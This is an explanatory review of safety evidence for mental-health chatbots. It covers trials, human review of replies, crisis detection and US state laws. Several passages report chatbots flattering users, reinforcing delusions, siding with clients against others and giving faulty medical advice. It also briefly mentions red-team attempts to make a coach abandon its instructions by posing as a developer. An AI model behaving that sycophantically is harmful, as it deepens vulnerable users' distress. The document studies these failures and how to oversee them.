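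The first is reinforcement of delusions. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him signals through his router. Language models tend to agree with users, so the chatbot might help him list the signals. He takes this as independent confirmation and writes back with more certainty. The chatbot then bases its next reply on a conversation that already treats the signals as fact, so he and the chatbot can keep reinforcing each other.

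Diel and colleagues describe a test with simulated users in which chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, and did so more when the user only hinted at the belief than when they stated it openly. A safety check that screens for openly stated delusions could therefore miss some of the riskiest conversations. But that test was the only empirical study among the seven articles on psychosis, and it included no patients.

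Chatbots can also misjudge a crisis. In the studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed, chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but they rated some cases as more severe than professionals did and others as less severe. Underestimating severity can delay urgent help, while overestimating it can send people to emergency services unnecessarily and make them less willing to talk next time. Newer models may not make these errors, but updates can introduce new ones.

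Testing chatbots on single messages may miss problems that build up over a conversation. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an automated audit of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations. The researchers used 30 user profiles with vulnerabilities such as depression and psychosis, and found that chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thinking as a conversation went on.

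Dependence is harder to recognise because heavy use can look like success. A coach has reason to be pleased when someone logs in every day of an eight-week course, but a companion chatbot user with the same record could be withdrawing from friends and losing sleep. In interviews and online forums, users of companion chatbots have described cravings, relapses and neglected responsibilities. When the companion service Soulmate shut down, some users compared the loss to the death of a loved one.

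It is uncertain whether chatbot use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads to chatbot use. In a study of 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. In a randomised trial of 981 people, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that some people turn to chatbots because they are already struggling. If so, chatbots could still harm them, but a simple correlation between use and loneliness would exaggerate the chatbot's effect.

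The most serious reports come from individual cases. Families have filed lawsuits alleging that chatbots reinforced suicidal thoughts before a death, and journalists have described people whose delusions appeared or grew during long conversations. Diel and colleagues treat these accounts as unproven allegations and single cases, which cannot establish cause or frequency. Transcripts can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, and even one such reply justifies fixing the system. As in Clara's case, though, they can't show what would have happened to the person otherwise.

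Nobody knows how often generative chatbots cause these harms. The rate depends on how often vulnerable people raise a risky subject, how often the chatbot replies badly, and how often a bad reply harms the person. Most of the research uses simulated users and estimates only how often the chatbot replies badly. Diel and colleagues found no research establishing whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health, though one survey suggested that harmful content was uncommon in regular users' conversations.

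OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Many of them would have been distressed anyway, so the estimate indicates how many distressed people may use a chatbot, not how many it harms. If the chatbot caused a crisis in one in 1,000 of these people, it would harm about 1,000 people, but a trial would need tens of thousands of distressed users to detect the increase.

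## Trials of AI chatbots and the human supervision they included

Like a trial of an online course, a chatbot trial also tests the human work done alongside the chatbot, which can include reading its replies and contacting users about bad ones. In the trials so far, human involvement ranges from clinicians reading every reply to little more than reminder emails.

### Therabot, with clinicians reading the replies

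Therabot is a phone-based generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the Therabot study as the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the others on a waiting list. Therabot users received a daily prompt for four weeks and could then continue for another four weeks without prompts.

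Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* gives average falls of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder symptoms. These percentages compare users with their starting scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control group. The average participant sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot.

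Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), a blog post about the Therabot trial, reports that the researchers and trained clinicians examined all of the chatbot's responses. According to Fierce Healthcare, clinicians contacted participants 15 times about safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written, such as medical advice. Since the clinicians made these corrections by contacting participants, the participants must already have received the faulty replies. Reviewing every reply after the chatbot sends it can limit how long a mistake goes uncorrected, but it can't stop the user from seeing the mistake.

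Participants sent about 27,600 messages in total (106 × 260). If Therabot answered each one once, the 13 corrections amount to about one in every 2,100 replies, or one for every eight users. A very low error rate per message can therefore affect a substantial share of the people who use a chatbot for a month or two.

The staff's contacts probably explain little of the average improvement in symptoms, since the 28 contacts reached at most 28 of the 106 users. They matter much more for safety, because without them nobody would have corrected the medical advice or followed up on the suicidal thoughts. The trial therefore gives good evidence that Therabot reduces symptoms compared with waiting, but little evidence that it would be safe if nobody read its replies.

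### Chatbots tested with less human involvement

The trial of Limbic Care, a CBT app that uses generative AI, had no therapist involved and no staff member reading each reply. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues randomised 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression to the app or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both covered the same CBT material. The workbook presented it as text and images with blank boxes for answers, while the app worked through it in conversation and also offered open-ended emotional support.

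People opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook, although the researchers could not track the 10% of the workbook group who printed it. Symptoms did not improve more with the app despite the additional use. PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups, and anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. This fits the weak link between use and improvement in other apps. The trial had no untreated group, so some or all of the improvement could be natural recovery.

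McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot like this might need human supervision to improve symptoms. Guidance would be more likely to help than closer oversight, since it can get people to practise what they learn. But their trial tested neither, and in depression courses the average benefit of having a guide is less than one PHQ-9 point.

Software handled most safety tasks: screening users' messages for signs of a crisis, checking the language model's replies, and directing people to crisis services when necessary. Clinical researchers provided the human supervision by reading each week's answers to a survey about new physical or mental health problems. They could refer anyone in danger to crisis support but never had to. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one adverse event, none of them serious.

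Limbic Care's staff never had to step in, but this does not show that it is safer than Therabot. Its trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, and the average user spent one hour with the app, compared with six for Therabot. The Therabot team made about one correction for every 50 hours of use. At the same rate, Limbic Care's 326 hours would have contained six or seven replies that needed correcting, and a weekly survey could easily have missed them all. Users could also rate conversations as harmful. Only one received this rating, and a therapist judged it benign, but people do not always recognise a bad reply, especially one that agrees with them.

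The Woebot trial gives better evidence about the replies themselves. Woebot is a CBT chatbot that originally used only scripted replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 160 US adults to a generative or a scripted version for two weeks. About two-thirds of each group seem to have believed they had the generative version, so most people could not tell which one they were using. The comparison is therefore cleaner than in most chatbot trials, though the trial was too small and short to test symptoms. Users were about equally satisfied with the two versions. The generative version summarised users' problems more accurately. Users confirmed its summary 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted one.

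The system checked messages and replies automatically. One program screened for statements about self-harm or harming others, and the system never passed those messages to the language model. Another caught off-topic messages, such as attempts to change the chatbot's instructions. The model's instructions prohibited diagnosis and medical advice, and further filters checked each reply before the user saw it. Before the trial, testers tried the chatbot while playing 42 invented users.

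After the trial, two staff members read each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled any disagreements. They found no diagnosis, advice, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. By the rule for zero events (3 ÷ n), the true failure rate could be as high as 0.14%, or about one reply in 740. The limit could be higher because the replies went to only 81 people and mistakes may cluster in particular conversations.

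The reviewers' definition of failure was also narrow. When a user mentioned a hangover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The staff noted this as undesirable but did not count it as a failure because it broke none of the rules. Such a reply could harm someone with an alcohol problem. Staff read the replies only after the trial, so they could not have corrected a dangerous one in time.

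A trial from Palacký University in the Czech Republic had almost no human involvement during treatment. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared three weeks of ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, with ChatGPT and with no treatment. Solution-focused therapy helps people find small practical steps towards what they want. The 147 participants were English speakers, more than half of them in the United States. The researchers emailed everyone reminders twice a week. ChatMind automatically directed people who mentioned self-harm to a helpline. For the ChatGPT group, the researchers relied on OpenAI's built-in safety features.

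Compared with no treatment, both chatbots significantly lowered PHQ-9 depression scores, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and fewer people completed its sessions (39% compared with 62%). The trial had only 44 people in the ChatMind group and 60 in the ChatGPT group, so it was unlikely to detect a difference between the chatbots smaller than about 0.55 and can't show that a general chatbot works as well as a specialised one.

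Participants reported no safety incidents, but with 104 people assigned to a chatbot, the true rate could still be almost 3%. The trial suggests that some people's depression can improve after a few weeks of using a chatbot without a clinician or coach. It provides very little evidence about what would happen to people who reacted badly.

### Chatbots compared with human-led treatment

The largest comparison with human therapists tested Kai, a chatbot that Israeli students used through messaging apps. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomised 995 distressed students to Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. After treatment, anxiety scores were 2.2 points lower with Kai than with group therapy, and lower by about the same amount than on the waiting list. Kai also reduced depression by 2.0 points more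 than waiting did.

A later article by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), reports average scores for 977 students. It describes the same three groups over the same period with almost identical results, so the two articles probably cover mostly the same students and should not count as independent evidence.

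| Group | Anxiety before (GAD-7) | Anxiety after | Depression before (PHQ-9) | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai users' anxiety fell by only 0.9 points. More than half of Kai's advantage over group therapy came from a 1.2-point rise in the therapy group's anxiety. Kai may still have had a real benefit by protecting students from the effects of national stress during the trial. But anxiety rose as much in the therapy group as on the waiting list, so this therapy seems to have done nothing for anxiety. Psychologists led groups of about 20 students in weekly 90-minute sessions, which left little time for each person. Kai's advantage over this program is not evidence that it would match individual therapy, or even better group therapy. For depression, the difference between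 Kai and group therapy was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Kai also had human supervision. Software screened students' messages for signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe hopelessness and automatically gave crisis information. Licensed clinicians reviewed high-risk conversations in real time and could contact the student. A human support team was also available around the clock, according to a news release from Reichman University, where the researchers work. The trial therefore compared psychologists who treated everyone in a group with clinicians who stepped in only when software raised an alarm. The later article's results do not include the number of alarms or how often clinicians contacted a student, so it is hard to estimate how much human work Kai needed.

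The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. In Dolan (2026), *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, Shoshani argues that such a chatbot should be "constantly monitored by clinical professionals." Her position is notable because companies usually have a financial reason to claim that their products need fewer staff. Dolan also reports that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. If they act accordingly, some who need more help than Kai can give may reach a clinician only if those monitoring the chatbot notice them.

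Lumen, a voice-based coach, allows a closer comparison between software and a person because both deliver the same problem-solving treatment, in which people choose a problem, consider possible solutions and try one. *Study of a PST Trained Voice Enabled Artificial Intelligence Counselor* describes a trial that assigns 200 adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety to Lumen, a human coach or a waiting list in a 2:1:1 ratio. According to the trial's registration by the University of Illinois at Chicago, the human coach holds the first session in person and the other seven by video or telephone, while Lumen runs on an iPad.

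HealthDay's *AI-Based Coach Promising for Behavioral Therapy* (2023) reports an earlier pilot in which 42 people used Lumen, with effect sizes of about 0.5 for depression and anxiety compared with a waiting list. One of the pilot's authors had co-founded an AI company. The larger trial has about 100 people with Lumen and 50 with a human coach, so it has a good chance of detecting a difference between the two only if the effect size is at least 0.49. Guides in online courses usually add much less than that, so a non-significant result would not show that the human coach is unnecessary.

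### What automated safety checks caught in Ash

Ash is a publicly available generative mental health chatbot. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used it. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks. But the study had no control group and analyzed only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it is weak evidence of how much Ash itself helped. Even in this selected sample, the researchers classified 48% of users as non-responders.

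The study is more useful for its account of safety checks. A first filter looks for anything that might be harmful or outside the chatbot's role, and is designed to flag too much. A second language model then examines the flagged messages and either lets them through or replaces them, without needing a person's approval. For example, the first filter might flag any reply that mentions medication, and the second model might allow "ask your doctor about that" but block a recommended dose.

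The chatbot needs these filters. Hull and colleagues tested it on ten difficult scenarios involving problems such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts, and generated 100 replies to each. About 88% of the replies were acceptable, and roughly 120 were not. The researchers point out that human therapists had a similar pass rate in an earlier evaluation, but a chatbot, unlike a therapist, can talk to thousands of people at once. The 305 users were at lower risk than the people in the scenarios, because the study excluded anyone with a psychotic disorder or active suicidal thoughts.

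In real use, the software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions (1%) as a possible crisis. Clinicians read all 76 and agreed that each was a real alert and that Ash had directed the user to suitable help. The researchers also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions and found no missed crises.

This check of a random sample is valuable because reading only the flagged sessions can reveal false alarms but not missed crises. However, finding no missed crises in 1,200 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.25%, or about 19 missed crises among the 7,417 unflagged sessions. The software would then have caught 76 of 95 crises, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 100%. Narrowing that range would require a larger sample.

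The number of alerts also depends on how a service defines a crisis. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of another generative chatbot's users triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided none of these users needed a call or message. In the Therabot trial, clinicians intervened over safety 15 times among 106 users. These figures could reflect differences in the users, the chatbots or the staff's threshold for acting, so a service can't predict its own workload from them with much confidence.

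### The gap between trials and public use

The table compares whom each study excluded, how it checked the chatbot's replies, and how the developer was involved.

| Chatbot | People the study excluded | Checks on replies | Developer's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | People outside its three diagnostic groups | Researchers and clinicians read all replies and contacted users about bad ones | Dartmouth tested its own chatbot |
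| Limbic Care | People in therapy or who reported a risk of harming themselves or others | Automatic checks; a therapist reviewed the one conversation a user rated harmful | Authors work at Limbic |
| Woebot | People with suicidal plans or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year | Automatic checks; staff read all generated replies after the trial | All authors work at Woebot Health |
| ChatMind | People in psychiatric treatment | Automatic detection of crisis language | An app with the same parent company helped recruit participants |
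| Kai | People with psychosis or acute suicidality, or already in treatment | Automatic checks; clinicians reviewed high-risk conversations in real time | Lead author is Kai.ai's chief psychologist |
| Ash | People with psychotic disorders, severe substance problems or active suicidal thoughts | Automatic checks; clinicians read flagged sessions afterwards | Two of the four authors work at its developer, Slingshot AI |

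Most of these studies excluded the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. A public app can ask users whether they are suicidal or psychotic, but people may lie, misunderstand the question or become ill later. When Hull and colleagues studied Ash, they had 845 people left after removing suspected fraud, refusals and technical failures, and 540 of them did not meet the clinical criteria. Some probably had symptoms too mild for the study and others too severe, but both groups can use a public chatbot.

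Users outside a trial may also have nobody who asks how they are. In the Limbic Care trial, participants answered a safety question every week and were paid to complete the surveys, and 83% of the app group were still responding in the sixth week. A company that drops the survey loses the main way the trial's staff could learn that someone had become worse.

Therabot's supervision would be especially hard to reproduce. If 100,000 people used it as the trial's participants did, staff would have to read replies to about 26 million messages. At the trial's rates, they would also contact users roughly 14,000 times about safety concerns and 12,000 times to correct a reply. A company could reduce this work by reading only conversations that software flags, as Kai's clinicians did, but the Therabot trial does not show how many of those 26,000 problems the software would find.

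Developers often have the technical access and money to run a trial, and their involvement does not make the results wrong. The Limbic Care team, for example, published a result that did not favour its app on symptoms. But developers also choose the comparison, the definition of a bad reply and often the people who judge the replies. Woebot Health's staff wrote the rules for their chatbot and then decided whether it had broken them. Independent reviewers could have checked the same transcripts for problems that the rules did not cover.

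Companies replace the language models behind these chatbots faster than researchers can test them. The Woebot trial used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family in 2023, and the ChatGPT group in the Czech trial mostly used GPT-4o. Newer models are far more capable, and their mistakes may be rarer but harder for a reviewer to notice. A trial's symptom results could still be a reasonable guide after a company replaces the model, even if its count of bad replies is not.

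### The trial that would fill the gap

None of these trials randomised users of the same generative chatbot to more or less human involvement. Comparing Therabot with Limbic Care cannot isolate the effect of human involvement, because the two also differ in their users, treatment, length of use and most other respects.

A factorial trial could test guidance and oversight together. Everyone would use the same version of the chatbot, go through the same screening and have the same automatic crisis checks. Half would receive a weekly message from a coach who encourages them to practise but never sees the chatbot's replies. Separately, the researchers would randomise how closely clinicians check the chatbot. For half of the users, clinicians would read every reply within a day and correct bad ones. For the other half, they would read only the conversations that software flags. This produces four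 groups:

| | Clinicians read flagged conversations | Clinicians read every reply |
|---|---|---|
| **No coach** | Least human involvement | More oversight only |
| **Weekly coach** | More guidance only | More of both |

The main measure would be symptoms for guidance and, for oversight, the share of users who received a harmful reply that nobody corrected within a day. To measure this share fairly, independent clinicians would have to read transcripts from all four groups without knowing which group each came from. They should read them in batches during the trial, with a rule for helping anyone they find in danger, because it would be unethical to leave a suicide plan until the analysis.

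Detecting a guidance effect of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 1,400 people, half with a coach and half without. The same trial could also test oversight by having clinicians read every conversation for half the participants and only flagged conversations for the other half. If 2% of users were left with an uncorrected harmful reply in the first group and 6% in the second, detecting that difference would take about 370 people per group, so 1,400 would be more than enough. If a quarter of participants missed the final assessment, the trial would need to recruit nearly 1,900 people, which would still be far too few to compare rates of suicide attempts.

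The researchers would also need to keep oversight from turning into guidance. If a clinician phones a user to correct a reply and then spends ten minutes discussing the user's week, the user is also receiving human support. Sending brief, standard correction messages and calling only people who might be in danger would reduce this problem. Everyone should also know from the start that staff may read their conversations, because expecting a clinician to read them may change how people use the chatbot, even if no clinician ever contacts them.

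## How humans review AI conversations: every message, alerts or samples

No randomised trial has tested how closely a service should check a chatbot, so services must rely on general arguments about human attention and on the experience of a few organisations.

A human in the loop may approve each reply before the user sees it, watch the conversation live, or read each reply soon afterwards, as clinicians did in the Therabot trial. A human on the loop relies on automated checks of every conversation, reads the flagged ones and a sample of the rest, and monitors overall performance.

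Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 replies in a night and one recommends a dangerous dose of sleeping pills. A reviewer in the loop reads all 1,000 and has to notice the bad one. A reviewer on the loop might read 30, and will see the bad one only if software flags it or it happens to be in the sample.

### Reading everything and reading selectively

The best reason to read every message is that reviewers don't have to predict what will go wrong. Staff who read Woebot's transcripts noticed the hangover reply that its automatic checks had missed. Reviewers who approve replies before they are sent can also stop bad ones from reaching the user. But someone who writes at two in the morning might then wait hours for a clinician's approval, and much of a chatbot's appeal is that it answers at once.

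With selective review, the AI can still answer immediately, and clinicians can focus on the conversations most likely to need their attention. Grow Therapy's clients had 352,649 conversations with its AI coach in about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day. Scult and colleagues argue that asking clinicians to read every output at this scale is impractical and may reduce safety, because people are bad at watching for rare errors.

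Their evidence comes from research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert during a long watch. They write that even highly motivated people struggle to keep looking for rare events for more than 30 minutes, citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance*. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance.

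As chatbots improve and errors become rarer, reviewing their replies becomes more like Mackworth's task of watching a dial. Therabot's staff corrected about one reply in 2,100, and a reader who has found nothing wrong in the last 2,000 replies will be tempted to skim the next one. Reading about someone's week is still more absorbing than watching a dial, and a clinician who has to rate every reply can't just stare at the screen.

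The other concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. A clinician who has approved 100 sensible replies may assume that the next is sensible too. Scult and colleagues argue that selective review reduces both fatigue and automation bias, but they did not measure either in their reviewers. Automation bias can also affect selective review, because software chooses what people read. A clinician who sees that the software rated a conversation "good" may agree too easily.

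The vigilance research is a good reason not to assume that full review is error-free. It doesn't show that clinicians who read every message miss more than a system that shows them only a small share of messages.

### Full review in practice

Alan, a health and insurance company in Paris, runs a chat service where members ask doctors medical questions. In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot, Mo, within this service. Mo answers within seconds, and a general practitioner must rate each message within 15 minutes. One of the four ratings hides the message from the patient and requires the doctor to take over. After every conversation, the doctor reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or add to Mo's advice.

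During the three-week study, 298 patients completed a conversation with Mo. Doctors rated 45 of its 1,265 messages as poor and hid three more, about one in 26 in total. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but judged no conversation dangerous overall. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm.

The 15-minute limit protects patients less than it seems to. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, and patients typically took 1.1 minutes to answer each one, so a whole conversation could end in about five minutes, before the doctor had to rate the first message. The doctor's message at the end may be the more important safeguard, because it reaches the patient while there is probably still time to correct the advice. It also gives the patient guidance from a human, in addition to the oversight of Mo's messages.

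Lizée and colleagues report no second, independent rating of the same messages, so the error rate includes only the bad messages the first doctor noticed, and the number missed is unknown. Five of the six authors work for Alan, which funded the study.

Mo's results are also a poor guide to psychological support, because the company switches Mo off in psychological emergencies. Mo classified 640 of the 1,566 conversations as outside its role, some because they showed signs of mental distress and others because they concerned matters such as insurance. People handled these instead.

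Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used closer supervision in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They tested AMIE, a Google chatbot, with 100 patients who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

A physician watched every chat with AMIE live through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to step in if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE's advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

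The physicians did not have to stop any of the chats, but they spoke to three patients about things discussed in them. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when to seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

The true rate of chats that needed stopping could still be as high as 3%, by the rule for zero events. The researchers switched to a faster version of the underlying model after 50 chats, so the upper limit for each version is about 6%.

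This was easier than reviewing chatbot conversations all day, because seven physicians shared the 100 chats. Each reviewed about 14 over several months, which left little chance to become tired or complacent. The physicians interviewed described a mostly observational role, the kind of work in which attention tends to lapse, according to vigilance research. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to test AMIE's limits.

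The study excluded people whose main complaint was about mental health, but one person whose appointment was for something else started a chat and turned out to want to discuss a mental health problem. Screening by the stated reason for a visit will therefore miss some people a service means to exclude.

As a second human check, the doctor was supposed to read the transcript before the patient's appointment, but often had no chance to. Doctors reported this in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned. Another 38 surveys were never returned, so the true share of unread transcripts is unknown. A service can require a clinician to review every conversation and still have many that nobody reads in time.

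### How the Grow Therapy system works

Grow Therapy starts overseeing its coach before release. The company's psychologists write the coach's instructions, as well as test conversations in which the risk emerges gradually. In one, a simulated client asks for help with anxiety, then slowly reveals that they are taking extra doses of a prescribed medicine. A coach that judged each message separately might miss the danger.

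A separate language model scores the coach's performance in these tests, and the company compares a sample of its scores with human ratings. Testers also try to trick the coach into abandoning its instructions, for example by pretending to be a developer. An outside security company runs similar tests. The tests also include harmless conversations, to check that the system does not treat ordinary distress as a crisis.

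Once the coach is in use, every client message goes to two language models at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, and the other looks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the second model finds a lower-level concern, the system asks the client about their safety and suggests resources. For example, the system might ask a client who describes fights with a partner whether they feel safe at home.

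If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays the number of the US suicide and crisis line, and alerts the client's therapist. The therapist then decides whether the client can use the coach again. Scult and colleagues do not report how quickly therapists respond. If an alert arrives at midnight, the client may have only the crisis line until morning.

The second model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, so it can miss a bad reply to a calm client, such as the one-sided advice about the friend with bipolar disorder. The system has to find such mistakes later.

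Another language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset. They give priority to conversations with safety alerts and read a larger share of unusually long or low-scoring ones. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline and to look for problems the software missed.

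### What the reviewers found

According to Scult and colleagues, reviewers found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need. The company changed the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report that unnecessary interruptions fell without making the system worse at detecting real danger.

The coach also sided with clients in their conflicts with other people, partly because it retained earlier exchanges. The more of a client's account it retained, the more it adopted the client's view. The company shortened the coach's memory, and scores for avoiding this kind of agreement improved.

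The second problem is a good reason to read whole conversations. Someone approving messages one at a time could find each reply kind and reasonable, even as the conversation moved steadily towards blaming the friend. The fix, a shorter memory, might also make the coach forget something important the client said earlier, so it needs checking too.

Scult and colleagues also report that human reviewers confirmed flagged conversations as lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. This shows that the software's scores help reviewers choose what to read, but not how many poor conversations it finds. That depends on the share of conversations it flags. If that share is f, then:

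share of poor conversations that the software flags = 4f ÷ (1 + 3f)

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of poor conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

Scult and colleagues write that the flags capture a "substantial proportion" of quality problems, but they do not report what share of conversations was flagged. If it was 5%, more than four-fifths of the poor conversations were among the unflagged ones, which reviewers only sampled. Automation bias could also explain part of the fourfold difference if reviewers knew which conversations the software had flagged.

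Reviewers were less likely to find a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the safety system had already stepped in. Scult and colleagues suggest that the intervention had steered the conversation back on course. Alternatively, the scoring model may lower the score of any conversation that stops abruptly, even if stopping it was right.

The paper does not report how many conversations clinicians read, what share they found poor, or how many emergencies the safety model missed. The study had no comparison group with full review or with no human review. About 62% of conversations ended with the client using more positive language, but a language model made that judgement, and many people might sound more hopeful after writing about a problem anywhere.

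Of the two authors who do not work at Grow Therapy, one advises the company and the other is collaborating with it on research, so neither is fully independent. The two repairs are still believable, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, but the claim that the system is safe at this scale needs figures that outsiders can check.

### Why a small sample misses rare emergencies

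To see how alerts and samples work together, suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, 500 of which involve an emergency. Its detector flags 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and does not flag 98% of the other conversations (its specificity).

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 97,510 | 97,535 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

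Only 19% of the flagged conversations (475 of 2,465) are real emergencies, even though the detector is accurate by most standards. Emergencies are so rare that a 2% error rate among the other conversations produces four times as many false alarms as correct flags. Clinicians who read the flags must stay alert while dismissing four out of five. If they wrongly dismissed 5% of the real emergencies, about 24 more would go without help, almost doubling the number missed.

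Having clinicians read every conversation would not necessarily catch more emergencies. Clinicians who caught 95% of them would miss 25, the same number as the detector. If fatigue lowered their catch rate to 80%, they would miss 100. The two methods work best together if they make different mistakes. Clinicians with an 80% catch rate would find about 20 of the detector's 25 misses, provided those were no harder for a person to spot than other emergencies, but they would have to read all 97,535 unflagged conversations.

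A small random sample can't replace that reading. About one in 3,900 unflagged conversations is a missed emergency, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 77% chance of containing no missed emergencies. Clinicians would need to read about 11,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Finding no missed emergencies in the 1,000 would also prove little, because by the rule for zero events, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations could still be missed emergencies. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 290 people, and its sensitivity would be only 62%.

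The sample is better at exposing a very bad detector. If the detector caught only half of the emergencies, a sample of 1,000 would have a 92% chance of including at least one miss. But the sample would not reveal a small decline. If the service adjusted its thresholds to reduce false alarms, as Grow Therapy did, and sensitivity fell from 95% to 93%, the detector would miss ten more people in danger, but the sample would look almost the same.

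Reviewers can improve their chances of finding missed emergencies by reading more of the conversations where misses are likely, such as those that came close to triggering an alert. They can also send simulated emergencies through the system. If the detector caught 190 of 200, its sensitivity to emergencies of that kind would probably be between 91% and 97%. Real people may hint at danger less clearly than the simulated ones, so reviewers would still need to read real conversations.

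### What current rules require

US state laws on AI therapy mostly regulate who may provide it, and are stricter about therapy than about self-help. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025 (Quartz, 2026), bars licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even if they read every message afterwards. A professional may use AI to draft a treatment plan, but must review and approve it.

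The Illinois act also bars these professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this could cover software that looks for suicidal thoughts, even though such software is one of the main safeguards in selective review. The act exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) allows licensed professionals to involve AI in therapeutic communication only if they interact with the client and the AI in real time. The bill requires "active participation" and excludes later review. Mo's 15-minute system would not meet this standard for psychotherapy, and a silent observer like those in the AMIE study probably would not either.

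The Colorado act exempts coaching, therapeutic homework and other self-help tools if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly state that they are not a substitute for clinical care. It does not require anyone to review conversations with these tools. Two chatbots that give similar replies could therefore face very different rules, depending on whether they offer treatment or coaching.

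*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) also lists new laws in Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Maine and Vermont prohibit AI from providing therapy independently. Vermont exempts approved research, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Tennessee prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. From January 2027, Rhode Island will prohibit licensed professionals from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions.

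Utah relies more on disclosure. According to Quartz, a chatbot could meet Utah's requirements and still count as an illegal therapist in Illinois. Aldhalimi (2026) compared laws and bills in four states and called for a risk-based federal framework, because differences between states leave people unevenly protected.

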